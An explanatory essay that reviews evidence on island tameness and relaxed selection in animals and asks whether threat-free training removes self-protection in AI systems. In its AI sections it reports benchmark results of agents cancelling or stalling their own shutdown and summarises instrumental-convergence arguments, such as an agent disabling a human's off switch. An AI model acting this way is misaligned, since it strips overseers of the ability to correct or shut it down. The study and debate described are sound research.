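# Relaxed selection, the loss of antipredator behavior, and what it suggests about self-protection in trained AI systems

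## The analogy and the terms it needs

Animals on remote islands often show little fear of people or predators, a pattern biologists call island tameness. Charles Darwin described a well-known case after visiting the Galápagos Islands in 1835. A common explanation is that wariness takes time and energy but helps only where something hunts the animal, so a population that lives without predators for many generations can lose it. Something similar might happen in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. If nothing in training threatens a system's operation, the system might never learn to protect itself, and it might lose any self-protective behavior it started with.

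In an account reprinted by NCSE, a science-education organization in the United States, Darwin wrote that the land birds of the Galápagos often came close enough to kill with a switch. He pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun, and a mockingbird landed on a pitcher he was holding and drank from it. On Charles Island, about six years after settlers arrived, he saw a boy sitting by a well and killing doves and finches as they came to drink. The boy did this regularly, and the birds had not learned to stay away.

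Darwin concluded that fear of humans is an instinct separate from general caution. Geese on the Falkland Islands nested on islets, which he took as a precaution against foxes, yet this caution did not make them any warier of people. He also concluded that individual birds do not learn to fear humans quickly, even when persecuted, and that the fear becomes hereditary over many generations. On his account, the Galápagos birds had not yet acquired it. Other cases, such as island lizards with warier mainland relatives, involve the loss of behavior that the animals' ancestors probably had. This difference matters for AI systems too.

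### Selection, relaxed and reversed

Natural selection needs three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. A hawk that catches the less watchful finches is a source of selection for watchfulness. Antipredator behavior is any behavior that lowers an animal's risk of being killed by a predator, such as vigilance, flight or avoidance of a predator's scent.

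Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, in *Relaxed selection in the wild* (2009), define relaxed selection as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that used to be important in maintaining a trait. They treat the total selection on a trait as a sum of vectors, one per source, each with its own direction and strength. For a single trait such as wariness, this amounts to adding signed numbers:

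total selection = selection from predators + selection from food supply + selection from mating + …

Removing predators removes one source of selection on an antipredator trait, and the trait's fate depends on the net effect of the remaining sources. Selection can still favor the trait if it has another use. Some bushcrickets that reproduce asexually no longer need to hear a mate, but their hearing persists, perhaps because it helps them avoid bats. The net effect can also be close to zero. If nothing ever triggers an escape response, an animal with a weaker response is no worse off. Selection can also act against a trait. When the ancestors of whales spent more time in the ocean, selection for efficient movement probably worked against legs.

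The whale case is an example of reversed selection, in which selection acts against a trait it used to favor. Lahti and colleagues do not use that term, but they stress that although biologists can often predict how a trait will change when a strong new source of selection appears, "no clear prediction emerges" when one disappears. Anyone arguing from island animals to AI therefore has to specify what else acts on the behavior once the predators are gone.

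### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model behaves. They start at random values.

In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. For each passage it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The lower the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, the larger its error. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the error. This set of numbers is the gradient, and a parameter update is one small step against it:

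new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

Pretraining repeats this step many times. The finished model can continue almost any kind of text, including stories in which people and machines fight to stay alive. This ability is one possible source of self-protection that does not depend on threats in training.

Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces whole attempts at a task, such as an answer, a program or a series of actions on a computer. A person, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. In a simple version, the update makes the choices in an attempt more probable if the attempt scored better than expected, and less probable if it scored worse. How much each parameter changes depends on how far the reward was from what was expected and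 on how strongly that parameter influenced the choices.

A training run of this kind alters one set of parameters, whereas natural selection changes a population through births and deaths. In the analogy, the score corresponds to survival and reproduction, and a source of selection is any feature of the tasks or the scoring that makes a behavior affect the update.

Threat-free training is training in which nothing the system does affects whether anyone interrupts it, shuts it down or replaces it. Interruptions can still happen. For example, a run that cuts off every attempt after 20 steps is threat-free if no behavior makes the cutoff more or less likely. A run is not threat-free if the system can see an operator coming and disable the off button.

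### Self-protection as behavior

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file editors and schedulers. It defines self-preservation as blocking, postponing or undoing a step that would shut the agent down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it. Self-protection means the same thing but suggests less about instincts. The definition doesn't require fear, a wish to live or intent. It also disregards the reason an agent gives, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from whatever drives its actions.

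An agent shows self-protection if it argues for its own continuation, stalls, files a misleading report about itself, or cancels a scheduled shutdown. Zhang and colleagues exclude some behaviors that look similar: checking the facts or trying a legitimate smaller fix first, refusing to take part in the scenario at all, and doing poor work across the whole task.

By this measure, current systems do protect themselves, at least under pressure. Across 15 models and 6,944 test episodes, Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote most of the scenarios to push agents toward self-preservation, so these rates don't describe everyday use. In some scenarios, more than the agent's own survival was at stake. When the test called for a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent showed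 self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The figure rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Both kinds of case count because the agent works against its own removal in each.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody appears to have published the full argument from relaxed selection to AI training. Assembled from parts that various authors have defended, it has four premises:

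1. Animals have antipredator behavior because predators were a source of selection for it.
2. When the predators disappear, the behavior tends to weaken or vanish over generations, unless something else maintains it.
3. Gradient-based training, meaning training by the small parameter updates described above, shapes a network much as selection shapes a population. It builds up behavior that improves the score and does not maintain behavior that makes no difference.
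4. In threat-free training, self-protection never improves the score.

People can draw two different conclusions from this. One is that training without threats will not produce self-protection (the acquisition claim). The other is that it will remove self-protection a system already has (the loss claim).

The acquisition claim holds only if self-protection has no source other than threats during training. If it can also arise as a by-product of something that training rewards, or from the text the model learned to predict, the absence of threats is not enough to prevent it. The loss claim holds only if some process weakens the behavior over time. In animals, mutations accumulate in traits that selection no longer maintains, and selection removes traits that do more harm than good to fitness. Unless gradient-based training has some counterpart to these processes, a behavior that never comes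 up could remain in the parameters indefinitely. The acquisition claim could therefore be true even if the loss claim is false, because a system might gain no self-protection from threat-free training and still keep all it had at the start.

Island animals are also better evidence for the loss claim than for the other claim, because a population that became tame after its ancestors left the mainland has lost its wariness. A network that starts from random parameters and learns only to play chess has no wary ancestors. Its closest counterpart is Darwin's birds, which, as he interpreted them, had never acquired a fear of people. A language model at the start of reinforcement learning is more like a population newly arrived from the mainland, because it still has whatever it acquired in pretraining.

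### The dispute over survival drives

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, defended a version of the acquisition claim in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive, including taking over. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. Animals have survival as a goal because natural selection built it into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems had no such history and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct." They think people miss this because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win dominance. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the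 females do not seek dominance.

This removes one reason to expect self-protection in machines. There may be others, and the best-known candidate was already more than ten years old. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Once the robot is turned off, it plays no more chess, so letting someone turn it off rates very low by the robot's own standard.

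Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this point as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one such goal, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to still be around if it could advance that goal later, even if it doesn't value survival itself. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, because people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. He also allowed that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and that protecting its goals from change could matter more.

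The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange about their article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which an agent with no fear or survival instinct earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, unless it first presses a button that switches off the human. If nothing else can go wrong, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses, so pressing is the best policy for any *p* above zero. If pressing also reduces the reward by a fraction *c*, it is the best policy whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

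LeCun answered that the incentive ends once the coffee arrives, that competent designers would write safeguards into the objective, and that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in goals. Zador granted that disabling the human solves the toy problem but denied that it is a natural or likely solution. Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine*, later raised a related objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. A chess program's goal covers a single game or even a single move, and no chess engine resists a reboot just before checkmate. Developers can keep the goals of other systems just as conditional and short-lived.

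Boudry also writes that today's language models are completely indifferent to being shut down. The SURVAIVAL results contradict this if behavior is the test. He regards such episodes as role-play, in which a model uses patterns from human writing to continue a dramatic story. That may well explain many of them, but an agent can cancel its own shutdown even while role-playing. People also still make the instrumental argument. When a writer for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, he replied with a version of that argument, about intelligent agents that can create their own subgoals.

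Omohundro observed in his talk that evolution puts pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving AI would consider every possible vulnerability. This is the part of the instrumental argument that most damages the comparison with island animals. A bird that has never met a fox cannot work out that foxes are dangerous, but a system that plans ahead might work out that shutdown would end its task, even if its training contained no threats. It might also work this out again after training had erased the habit of self-protection, so the objection applies to the loss claim as well as the acquisition claim.

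The coffee argument assumes a good deal about the system. According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, the agent must understand enough of its situation to see that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. It also needs a goal that shutdown would keep it from achieving. Russell's toy problem establishes what the best policy is, which need not be the policy that training finds. Alexander Turner, who proved some of the formal results on this subject, made a similar complaint about the 2019 debate on instrumental convergence. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he said the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it.

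## Evidence that island animals are less wary

Darwin judged tameness by how easily he could reach a bird. Biologists now usually measure flight initiation distance, which is how close an approaching threat gets before the animal flees. To measure it, a researcher walks toward the animal at a steady pace. A shorter distance means a tamer animal. People are reasonable stand-ins for predators in these tests. The review *Island tameness* (Cooper and Pérez-Mellado, 2010) reports that animals respond to an approaching person much as escape theory predicts, fleeing sooner when the risk is higher.

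The argument from island animals to AI depends on its second premise, that antipredator behavior tends to weaken once predators are gone. If so, flight distances should be shorter on islands than on the mainland, and shortest where predators are fewest. Many lizards fit this pattern, but there are clear exceptions, and the cause of the difference is harder to establish than the difference itself.

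### Sixty-six lizard species

Early evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes and comparisons of a few populations. In *Island tameness*, Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compiled published flight distances for 66 lizard species, 25 of them from islands. They included only trials in which a researcher walked toward the lizard without stopping, at 0.4 to 1.2 meters per second, and excluded populations that were used to people. Habituation, in which animals stop reacting to harmless visitors, is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

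They analyzed the data with multiple regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Their best-fitting model has this form:

flight distance = baseline + effect of distance from the mainland + effect of body length + effect of approach speed + unexplained remainder

The model uses the logarithms of distances and lengths, so it estimates proportional differences. It includes body length and approach speed because larger lizards flee earlier, and lizards of any size flee earlier from a faster walker. Without these terms, a difference in body size between island and mainland species could be mistaken for tameness.

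The farther a species lived from the mainland, the closer it let people come. The three factors together explained 43% of the variation among species, with body length having the strongest effect. A model that used body length, approach speed, and whether a species lived on an island, rather than its distance from the mainland, explained 40% and also found shorter flight distances in island species.

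Island area might also matter, because larger islands tend to hold more kinds of predators. Cooper and colleagues could not separate area from isolation in the full dataset, because every mainland species had an isolation distance of zero and a continent-sized land area. The two measures were therefore almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96), and neither had a significant effect when both were in the model. They were less correlated among island species alone, where isolation, but not area, predicted flight distance. The best model for island species explained 65% of the variation. However, 25 species are too few to rule out an effect of area.

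The choice of species is a bigger problem. Thirteen of the 25 island species are anoles, a group of small climbing lizards, and all of them come from large Caribbean islands 700 to 900 kilometers from the mainland. The dataset includes no mainland anoles. If anoles let people come close wherever they live, including so many of them would make lizards on remote islands look tamer than they generally are. Cooper and colleagues also tried models that account for how closely the species are related. These fit worse than ordinary regression, which suggests that close relatives do not have similar flight distances because of ancestry alone. This is somewhat reassuring, but settling the question would require data on mainland anoles.

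The paper has data on three species of chuckwalla, a genus of large desert lizards. The mainland species fled when researchers were an average of 18.9 meters away. The two island species fled at 4.5 and 1.4 meters, with the shorter distance on the more remote island. The researchers approached all three species at the same speed. Both island species are larger than the mainland one, so based on size alone, one would expect them to flee sooner.

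The lizards might also have been tame before they reached the islands. Lizards that rarely flee could be better at settling remote islands, in which case their mainland relatives should be tame as well, but the mainland chuckwalla is far from tame. Even so, the first few arrivals on an island could have been unusually bold for their species, either by chance (a founder effect) or because bold animals are more likely to make the crossing.

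### One species on 37 Greek islands

Islands that rising seas cut off from larger land avoid the problem of bold colonists. Most of the Cyclades, in the Aegean Sea, were once part of one large island. As the sea rose after the last ice age, it stranded Aegean wall lizards on more than 60 islands, each with its own subset of the original predators. These lizards rarely cross open water, and their ancestors did not have to be bold to end up on these islands.

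Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues measured flight distance in 913 *Podarcis erhardii* lizards on 37 islands and at one mainland site (*Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*). Kinsey Brock made every approach, wearing the same clothes and walking at the same pace. The team sorted predators into six types: rats, sand boas, vipers, other snakes, birds of prey, and mammals such as feral cats and stone martens. Lizards fled earlier on islands with more of these types (r = 0.62). The presence of mammals added about 60 centimeters to flight distance, and birds of prey about 40. Fleeing early helps against both because they attack fast from a distance, whereas vipers lie in wait.

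Averaging the site means gives a flight distance of about 240 centimeters for the five sites with all six predator types and about 150 for the eight islets with no predators. If relaxed selection is the cause, it has shortened flight distance by a little over a third, but the lizards still run. On one predator-free islet, Mikri Vigla, seven lizards fled at an average of 261 centimeters, almost as early as those on predator-rich Naxos. Most of these islands are therefore evidence that a defense weakens, but not that it is lost completely. On some of the oldest islands, though, Brock could get within arm's reach of the lizards, and after capture they sat in the hand without trying to escape.

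Time since isolation also seemed to matter. In a separate analysis of 17 islets that had split directly from large, predator-rich islands, lizards fled at shorter distances on islets that had been isolated longer (r = −0.48). Adding isolation time improved a model that already included current predators. But two extreme islets drive the pattern. Mando had been separate for only four years, and its lizards fled at 268 centimeters. On Chtenia, separate for about 450,000 years, the average was 100 centimeters. Mando also has three types of predators and Chtenia has none, so the effect of time is less certain than the effect of predators.

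Aegean wall lizards have a second defense, shedding the tail. The tail keeps thrashing and distracts the attacker, but the lizard loses stored fat and has to grow a new tail. Brock and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by squeezing each tail with calipers for 15 seconds. No lizards from Chtenia shed their tails, compared with 58% of those from Irakleia, which has all six types of predators. The rate rose with the number of predator types (r = 0.83), but time in isolation showed no additional effect. This analysis covered only 12 islets, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, it suggests that two defenses in the same animal can weaken on different schedules. Different self-protective behaviors in AI agents might not weaken together either.

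Among wild lizards, however, 85% on predator-free islets had previously lost a tail, compared with 67% elsewhere, probably because lizards on crowded islets fight and bite one another. The rate of tail loss is therefore a poor guide to the danger from predators.

Semegen, Fornberg and colleagues (2025), in *What Need for Speed?*, tested whether the same species also runs more slowly where predators are missing. They caught 526 lizards from 21 islands and one mainland site, let them warm up, and used a handclap and a soft brush to startle each one into running down a 2.3-meter track three times. Lizards from islands with cats or martens ran 32% faster on average than lizards from islands with no predators. Those that lived only with other kinds of predators ran at speeds in between. The lizards from Mando were the fastest, perhaps because its sandy ground makes a collision less dangerous.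 Without Mando, the site averages still differ by about 28%. However, only three of the islands had no predators.

Measuring sprint speed on a track avoids some of the noise in field measurements of flight distance. In *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behavior, Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022) point out that flight distance also depends on hunger, breeding condition, temperature, company and the distance to shelter. Any of these could differ consistently between islands and the mainland. But sprint speed depends heavily on muscle and leg length, so it is weaker evidence about wariness. Lizards from older islands ran more slowly, but island age did not improve models that already included predators. Semegen and colleagues think age matters mainly because islands lose predators over time.

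Neither Greek study can easily separate the effect of predators from that of population size, because small islands have both fewer predators and smaller lizard populations. In a small population, gene variants can spread or vanish by chance (genetic drift), and relatives mate more often (inbreeding). Drift should make some populations tamer and others warier, so it does not easily explain a trend across 37 islands, although it may explain single cases. Gavriilidi and colleagues cite a study of 13 populations of European minnow, a freshwater fish, that attributed their differences in boldness to drift. Inbreeding is harder to dismiss because it could change many populations in the same direction. Inbred leaf beetles were bolder than others in one experiment, and Semegen and colleagues note that inbreeding can make animals slower. Such effects would be strongest on small, old islands, which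 are also the most likely to lack predators.

Other explanations have less support. People lived on 11 of the 37 islands in Brock's study, but their presence was unrelated to flight distance, which counts against habituation to people. Flight distance was also unrelated to lizard density, plant cover and stone walls that offer shelter. Scarce food could favor tameness, because an animal that runs from a meal gives up more when food is hard to find. Cooper and colleagues considered this explanation, but the researchers whose data they used did not approach lizards that were eating.

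Comparing lava lizards within the Galápagos helps separate the effect of predators from other effects of island life, since all the lizards compared live on remote islands. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado report average flight distances of 0.2 to 1.1 meters on islets without cats, and 0.7 to 1.6 meters on islands where people have introduced cats. The ranges overlap, but flight distances tend to be longer where there are cats, as expected if predators make lizards warier.

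### Wallabies and flocking birds

There are fewer studies of other animals, and their results depend more on which behavior the researchers measured. Tammar wallabies, small relatives of kangaroos, spend less time watching for predators when they feed in larger groups. According to Gavriilidi and colleagues' survey, these wallabies adjust their behavior to group size on the Australian mainland and on islands with some predators, but not on an island with none. In a comparison of 14 species of kangaroos and wallabies, island animals were less wary and spent more time looking for food.

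The evidence from flight distance is less consistent. Cooper and colleagues report that Daniel Blumstein and a colleague compared kangaroo and wallaby species, accounting for their evolutionary relationships, and found no link between flight distance and living on an island. Blumstein and his colleague suggested that features of island life other than predation might contribute to tameness. But in Cooper and Pérez-Mellado's review, the flight distances of island tammar wallabies are only about a third as long as those of mainland ones. Both results can be right, because one species can become much tamer on islands while the family as a whole shows no trend, but this makes it risky to generalize from the tammar wallaby.

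Many birds gather in flocks, which gives them more eyes to spot a predator. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado describe a comparison of 46 bird species on 22 islands with their closest relatives on the mainland. Flocking did not differ in 35 of the species. In 10 of the other 11, the island birds flocked less, as expected.

### Islands where animals stayed wary

Some islands have plenty of predators. Vancouver Island has many predatory birds and mammals, and its marmots flee at about the same distance as their mainland relatives. Gavriilidi and colleagues also list three cases in which island animals were warier than mainland ones by at least one measure. Researchers attributed the greater wariness to polar bears for reindeer on the Norwegian island of Edgeøya, to rats for bull-headed shrikes on southern Japanese islands, and to human collectors for whiptail lizards in the Gulf of California.

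These explanations are plausible, but Gavriilidi and colleagues note that studies of island boldness seldom include even a rough estimate of predation. This makes the theory hard to test, because if researchers infer weak predation whenever animals are tame and strong predation whenever they are wary, no result can count against it.

A few results count against the simple claim that animals are less wary where they have fewer predators. California quail on Santa Catalina Island, off Los Angeles, flee at about the same distance as mainland quail even though some of their predators are missing. Among Balearic lizards on nine Spanish islets, flight distance did not correlate with predation. An earlier comparison of just two islets had found shorter flight distances where there were fewer predators, so the result can depend heavily on which islands researchers pick.

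Santa Catalina also has rattlesnakes. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (Hayes, Person and colleagues, 2024) found them more defensive than mainland rattlesnakes, although the researchers had expected them to be tamer. When a handler tried to pin and grasp the snakes, 7 of 10 island snakes tried to bite, compared with 3 of 20 from the mainland. Catching an island snake took about 16 seconds, compared with 8 for a mainland snake. When the researchers made the snakes bite a covered beaker, island snakes released about twice as much venom, after allowing for body size. The two groups rattled about equally often, and five of the nine measures did not differ.

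Hunting birds are scarcer on Santa Catalina than on the mainland, so they cannot explain the snakes' stronger defense. Hayes and colleagues think the most likely cause is the large number of mammals that people brought to the island, including cats, pigs and grazing animals. Grazers can trample snakes, though they do not eat them. If this explanation is right, a defense can grow stronger because it helps against something other than a predator. However, Hayes and colleagues looked for a cause only after seeing the result, and they did not test their explanation. They also caught the snakes as adults in the wild, so earlier experience may have contributed to the result.

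Alves-Nunes, Fellone and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, tested 47 pitvipers born in captivity to avoid the problem of earlier experience. The snakes belonged to three closely related Brazilian species. One lives on the mainland, and each of the other two lives on a single small island that was cut off from the mainland about 11,000 years ago. The researchers pushed a warm cloth opossum toward each snake 30 times and, in another session, swooped a stuffed owl at it 30 times. They expected the island snakes to lack some of the mainland snake's defenses.

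The island species kept nearly all of their defenses but used them in different proportions. The golden lancehead, whose island has no ground predators, fled from both models more often than the mainland snake did. The Alcatrazes lancehead struck most often. Body flattening is the only defense that may have disappeared. None of the eight Alcatrazes snakes did it, but eight animals are too few to be sure. A remaining predator could help explain why so many defenses survived, since the multipredator hypothesis holds that one predator can preserve defenses against others that are gone.

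The golden lancehead is also hard to classify as tame or wary. It fled more than the mainland snake, but the mainland snake more often stayed motionless, which is also a defense because birds detect snakes by their movement. Alves-Nunes and colleagues suggest that an animal that is rarely disturbed may react more readily when something approaches. If so, isolation from predators can make an animal more likely to flee.

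### Lost, or never acquired

*From tameness to wariness* (Mencía, Ortega and Pérez-Mellado, 2017) tested whether lizards around the Spanish island of Menorca recognize snakes by smell. The experiment used 24 lizards from each of five populations. Each lizard spent 15 minutes in a terrarium with paper that carried the scent of one of three snake species or no scent, and was tested on other days with the remaining treatments.

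Three of the populations were Balearic lizards, the native species. These lizards died out on Menorca, probably after people introduced predators, and now survive only on the islets around it. They behaved the same way whatever the scent. Italian wall lizards, which people brought to Menorca, reacted strongly to the scent of the false smooth snake, which eats lizards. They waited an average of 143 seconds before walking normally, compared with 59 seconds with no scent. They also moved in slow motion for almost two minutes and waved their tails, which may draw an attack away from the head and body.

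Balearic lizards may have lost the ability to recognize snake scents, but Mencía and colleagues suggest they may never have had it. The fifth population makes this second explanation more plausible. Moroccan rock lizards, another introduced species, share Menorca with snakes and also failed to react. Snakes may have trouble reaching the steep quarry walls where these lizards live, or the lizards' African ancestors may not have recognized snake scents either. Telling these explanations apart would require tests on the African populations.

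All comparisons between populations are uncertain to some degree because biologists cannot observe an island population's ancestors and must use living mainland animals in their place. Mainland animals have kept evolving too. If they have become warier since the populations separated, the difference reflects a gain in wariness on the mainland rather than a loss on the island. The Greek lizards offer better evidence of loss than most, because all the populations come from the same ancestral stock and are warier where there are more predators.

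These comparisons also do not establish the cause. Cooper and colleagues say that their data on 66 species provide no direct evidence that reduced predation produces tameness. An island lizard might flee late only because nothing has ever chased it, even if its genes are no different from a mainland lizard's. To separate inheritance from experience, researchers have to raise island and mainland animals under the same conditions, as they have done with northern quolls, small Australian marsupials.

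An AI developer can save a copy of a model before threat-free training begins, then give the saved copy and the trained model the same tests of self-protection. Biologists cannot make this comparison for the lizards of the Cyclades, because they cannot test the ones that lived there before the sea rose.

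## Whether the loss is inherited or learned, and how fast it happens

An animal can lack wariness for two reasons. Its population may have changed genetically over generations without predators, so that it never inherits the wariness its ancestors had. Or it may inherit everything it needs to become wary but never meet a predator. Biologists speak of evolutionary naivety when the isolation from predators spans evolutionary time, and ontogenetic naivety when it spans the animal's own lifetime (Van der Weyde, 2022).

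A researcher walking toward a tame lizard cannot tell whether it has lost an inherited wariness or only lacks experience with predators. When predators return, an inexperienced animal may become wary after one bad encounter, but a population that has lost the inherited basis of its wariness may need generations of selection to regain it.

Biologists can separate the two by taking animals from a wary population and a tame one, breeding both in captivity, and testing offspring that have never met a predator. They call this a common-garden experiment, after the practice of growing plants from different places in one plot. If inheritance and experience simply add up, the logic is:

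difference between wild adults = inherited difference + difference due to experience

difference between captive-born offspring = inherited difference

If the gap disappears among the offspring, experience caused it. If it stays just as large, the cause is inherited, and if it only shrinks, both contribute.

### Northern quolls after 13 generations

Northern quolls are spotted, kitten-sized marsupials that hunt small prey in northern Australia. Their numbers fell as poisonous cane toads spread across the region, because quolls eat the toads and die. In February and March 2003, conservationists moved 45 quolls to Astell Island and 19 to Pobassoo Island, according to a Northern Territory Government report. Astell had no toads, dingoes or cats. Quolls produce one generation a year, so by 2016 the Astell population had lived without dingoes and cats for 13 generations.

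That year the ecologist Chris Jolly and his colleagues tried to return some of the Astell quolls to the mainland, in Kakadu National Park, after training them not to eat toads. Mongabay's *Release the cats* (2022) recounts that the training worked but the release failed because of dingoes, which quolls had lived alongside for thousands of years.

To find out why, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, ran a common-garden experiment with four groups: wild-caught quolls from the island and the mainland, and captive-born offspring of each. To reach food, a quoll had to push its snout through a hole in a box (Yirka, 2018, *Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations*). The researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. The food was mealworms, and some boxes had no predator scent (Science News, *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls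 might endanger them*). A quoll that recognized a predator's scent would therefore have to choose between eating and avoiding the scent.

Wild mainland quolls avoided the scents of dingoes and cats, and so did their captive-born offspring, which had never met either predator. Wild island quolls and their offspring showed no aversion to either scent. The young of the two populations differed despite having the same experience, so the difference must be at least partly inherited. In a later essay, *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, Jolly and Phillips state that the quolls' loss "was evolved."

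The mainland mothers probably did not teach their young to avoid the scents. A quoll mother would have had to show her young what to avoid, and these families met no predators while they were together, according to an email from Jolly that a reader posted to BillTre's forum thread *Marsupial Loses Fear of Predators in 13 Generations*. Jolly also wrote that the team separated the young from their parents as early as was ethical. But a mother's past experience can sometimes affect her offspring in other ways, such as through her hormones, and ruling that out would require breeding a second generation in captivity.

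Chance is a weaker explanation. Many of the 45 founders should have carried any trait that was common on the mainland. The population then grew so fast that it outgrew its food supply within four years, and random changes in gene frequency are slower in large populations. Jolly and Phillips infer that there was selection against wariness, probably because of competition for food.

The loss took at most thirteen generations, and perhaps far fewer, because the aversion could have vanished well before anyone tested for it. Even thirteen generations is fast compared with the wall lizards of the Cyclades, many of which still run from people after thousands of years on islets without predators. The behaviors also differ, since the quolls lost a response to a scent, while the lizards flee when they see something approaching.

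### An attempt to train the fear back

If island quolls lacked only experience, a frightening encounter with a dingo should make them more cautious. Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, using captive-born quolls from the island stock. Several times, they put a live dingo or domestic dog near a quoll's cage and electrified the cage floor, so that a quoll foraging while the predator was present received a shock. Before and after the training, they measured how much food each quoll left in places that smelled of dingo. An animal that senses danger usually stops foraging sooner and leaves more food.

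The training made no discernible difference. Jolly and colleagues suggest that this method may not work, or that captive quolls that cannot recognize a natural predator may be very hard to teach within ethical limits. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. A quoll could also have learned to associate danger with the cage floor, or even with the sight of a dog, but not with a scent.

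The quolls could learn about some dangers, since the same island population had learned to leave toads alone. In his email, Jolly argued that avoiding toads is not comparable to avoiding predators. Refusing to eat one kind of animal is a single behavior that depends on a specific link between taste and illness, while avoiding predators requires many behaviors that work together before the predator is close. A general ability to learn from bad experiences is therefore not enough to restore every lost defense.

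### Defenses that each generation has to learn

Other animals lose their wariness in a single generation because they have to learn at least part of it. Blumstein's *Moving to suburbia* (2002) reviews experiments on tammar wallabies and a relative, the red-necked pademelon. Researchers gave animals with no experience of predators a choice between two feeders, one with a predator's droppings or urine underneath and the other with a plant-eater's. The animals did not avoid the predator's smell. Marsupials that live among predators do respond to such smells, so Blumstein concluded that marsupials have to learn to respond to them.

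The quoll experiment, published 16 years later, contradicts that conclusion as a general rule. Captive-born young of mainland quolls, which are marsupials, avoided dingo and cat scent though they had had no chance to learn to. The response to the same kind of cue can evidently be inborn in one species and learned in another.

Blumstein explains the wallabies' behavior by what an animal gives up when it avoids a predator's smell. The smell is an indirect sign of danger, since the predator may have left hours ago, and an animal that always avoids it loses places to feed. An animal that learns to avoid the smell only where predators live would give up those places only when doing so is worthwhile. A population of such animals would appear to lose the defense as soon as one generation grew up in safety, with no genetic change, and should regain it after exposure to predators.

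Wallabies' reactions to the sight of predators last longer without predators around. Kangaroo Island had been free of mammalian predators for about 9,500 years, apart from some cats and dogs brought by Europeans, which stayed mostly near settlements. When researchers showed captive wallabies from the island a model fox or cat, the animals watched more, ate less and thumped their feet in alarm. The same animals did not react to sound recordings of dingoes or eagles. Whether a population appears to have lost its fear can therefore depend on which sense researchers test.

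Research on captive birds suggests that much of their antipredator behavior can be lost in one generation. *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds* (2015) compared wild-caught parrots and songbirds with captive-born members of the same 16 species. A model predator drew a response from 90% of the wild-caught birds but only 10% of the captive-born ones. The captive-born birds had wild-caught parents, so there was almost no time for genetic change. The gap may not be entirely specific to predators, though. Being trapped may have made the wild-caught birds more fearful in general, and birds raised among people may get used to things looming over them.

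### Moose that lost calves to wolves

Moose in parts of Wyoming lived without wolves and grizzly bears for generations before the predators began to return. The biologist Joel Berger compared these moose with moose in Alaska, where both predators had remained. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Moose ravens and memories sharp teeth*, four out of ten calves in Alaska's Susitna River drainage reached their first birthday, compared with nine out of ten at even the worst site in Wyoming.

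Berger and his colleagues exposed moose in both places to the sounds and smells of predators. Wong reports in Scientific American that moose in areas without predators were six times less likely to recognize these cues. Alaskan moose often stopped feeding or took a defensive posture.

Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) report that Wyoming moose mothers became hypersensitive to wolf howls after losing calves to returning wolves. Newswise's *Yellowstone moose have lost some spring in their step* reports that their sensitivity to wolf calls increased fivefold. Berger concluded that a moose that loses even one calf may become as savvy as an Alaskan moose, and that the mechanisms for avoiding predators "are already in place."

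Moose mothers whose calves died became wary of howls too quickly for genetic change in the population to explain it. They must have kept the capacity for wariness through the period without dangerous predators, which Berger and colleagues put at 50 to 130 years for the prey they studied, but lacked a reason to use it. This makes moose the clearest case of a loss that one animal can reverse in its own lifetime.

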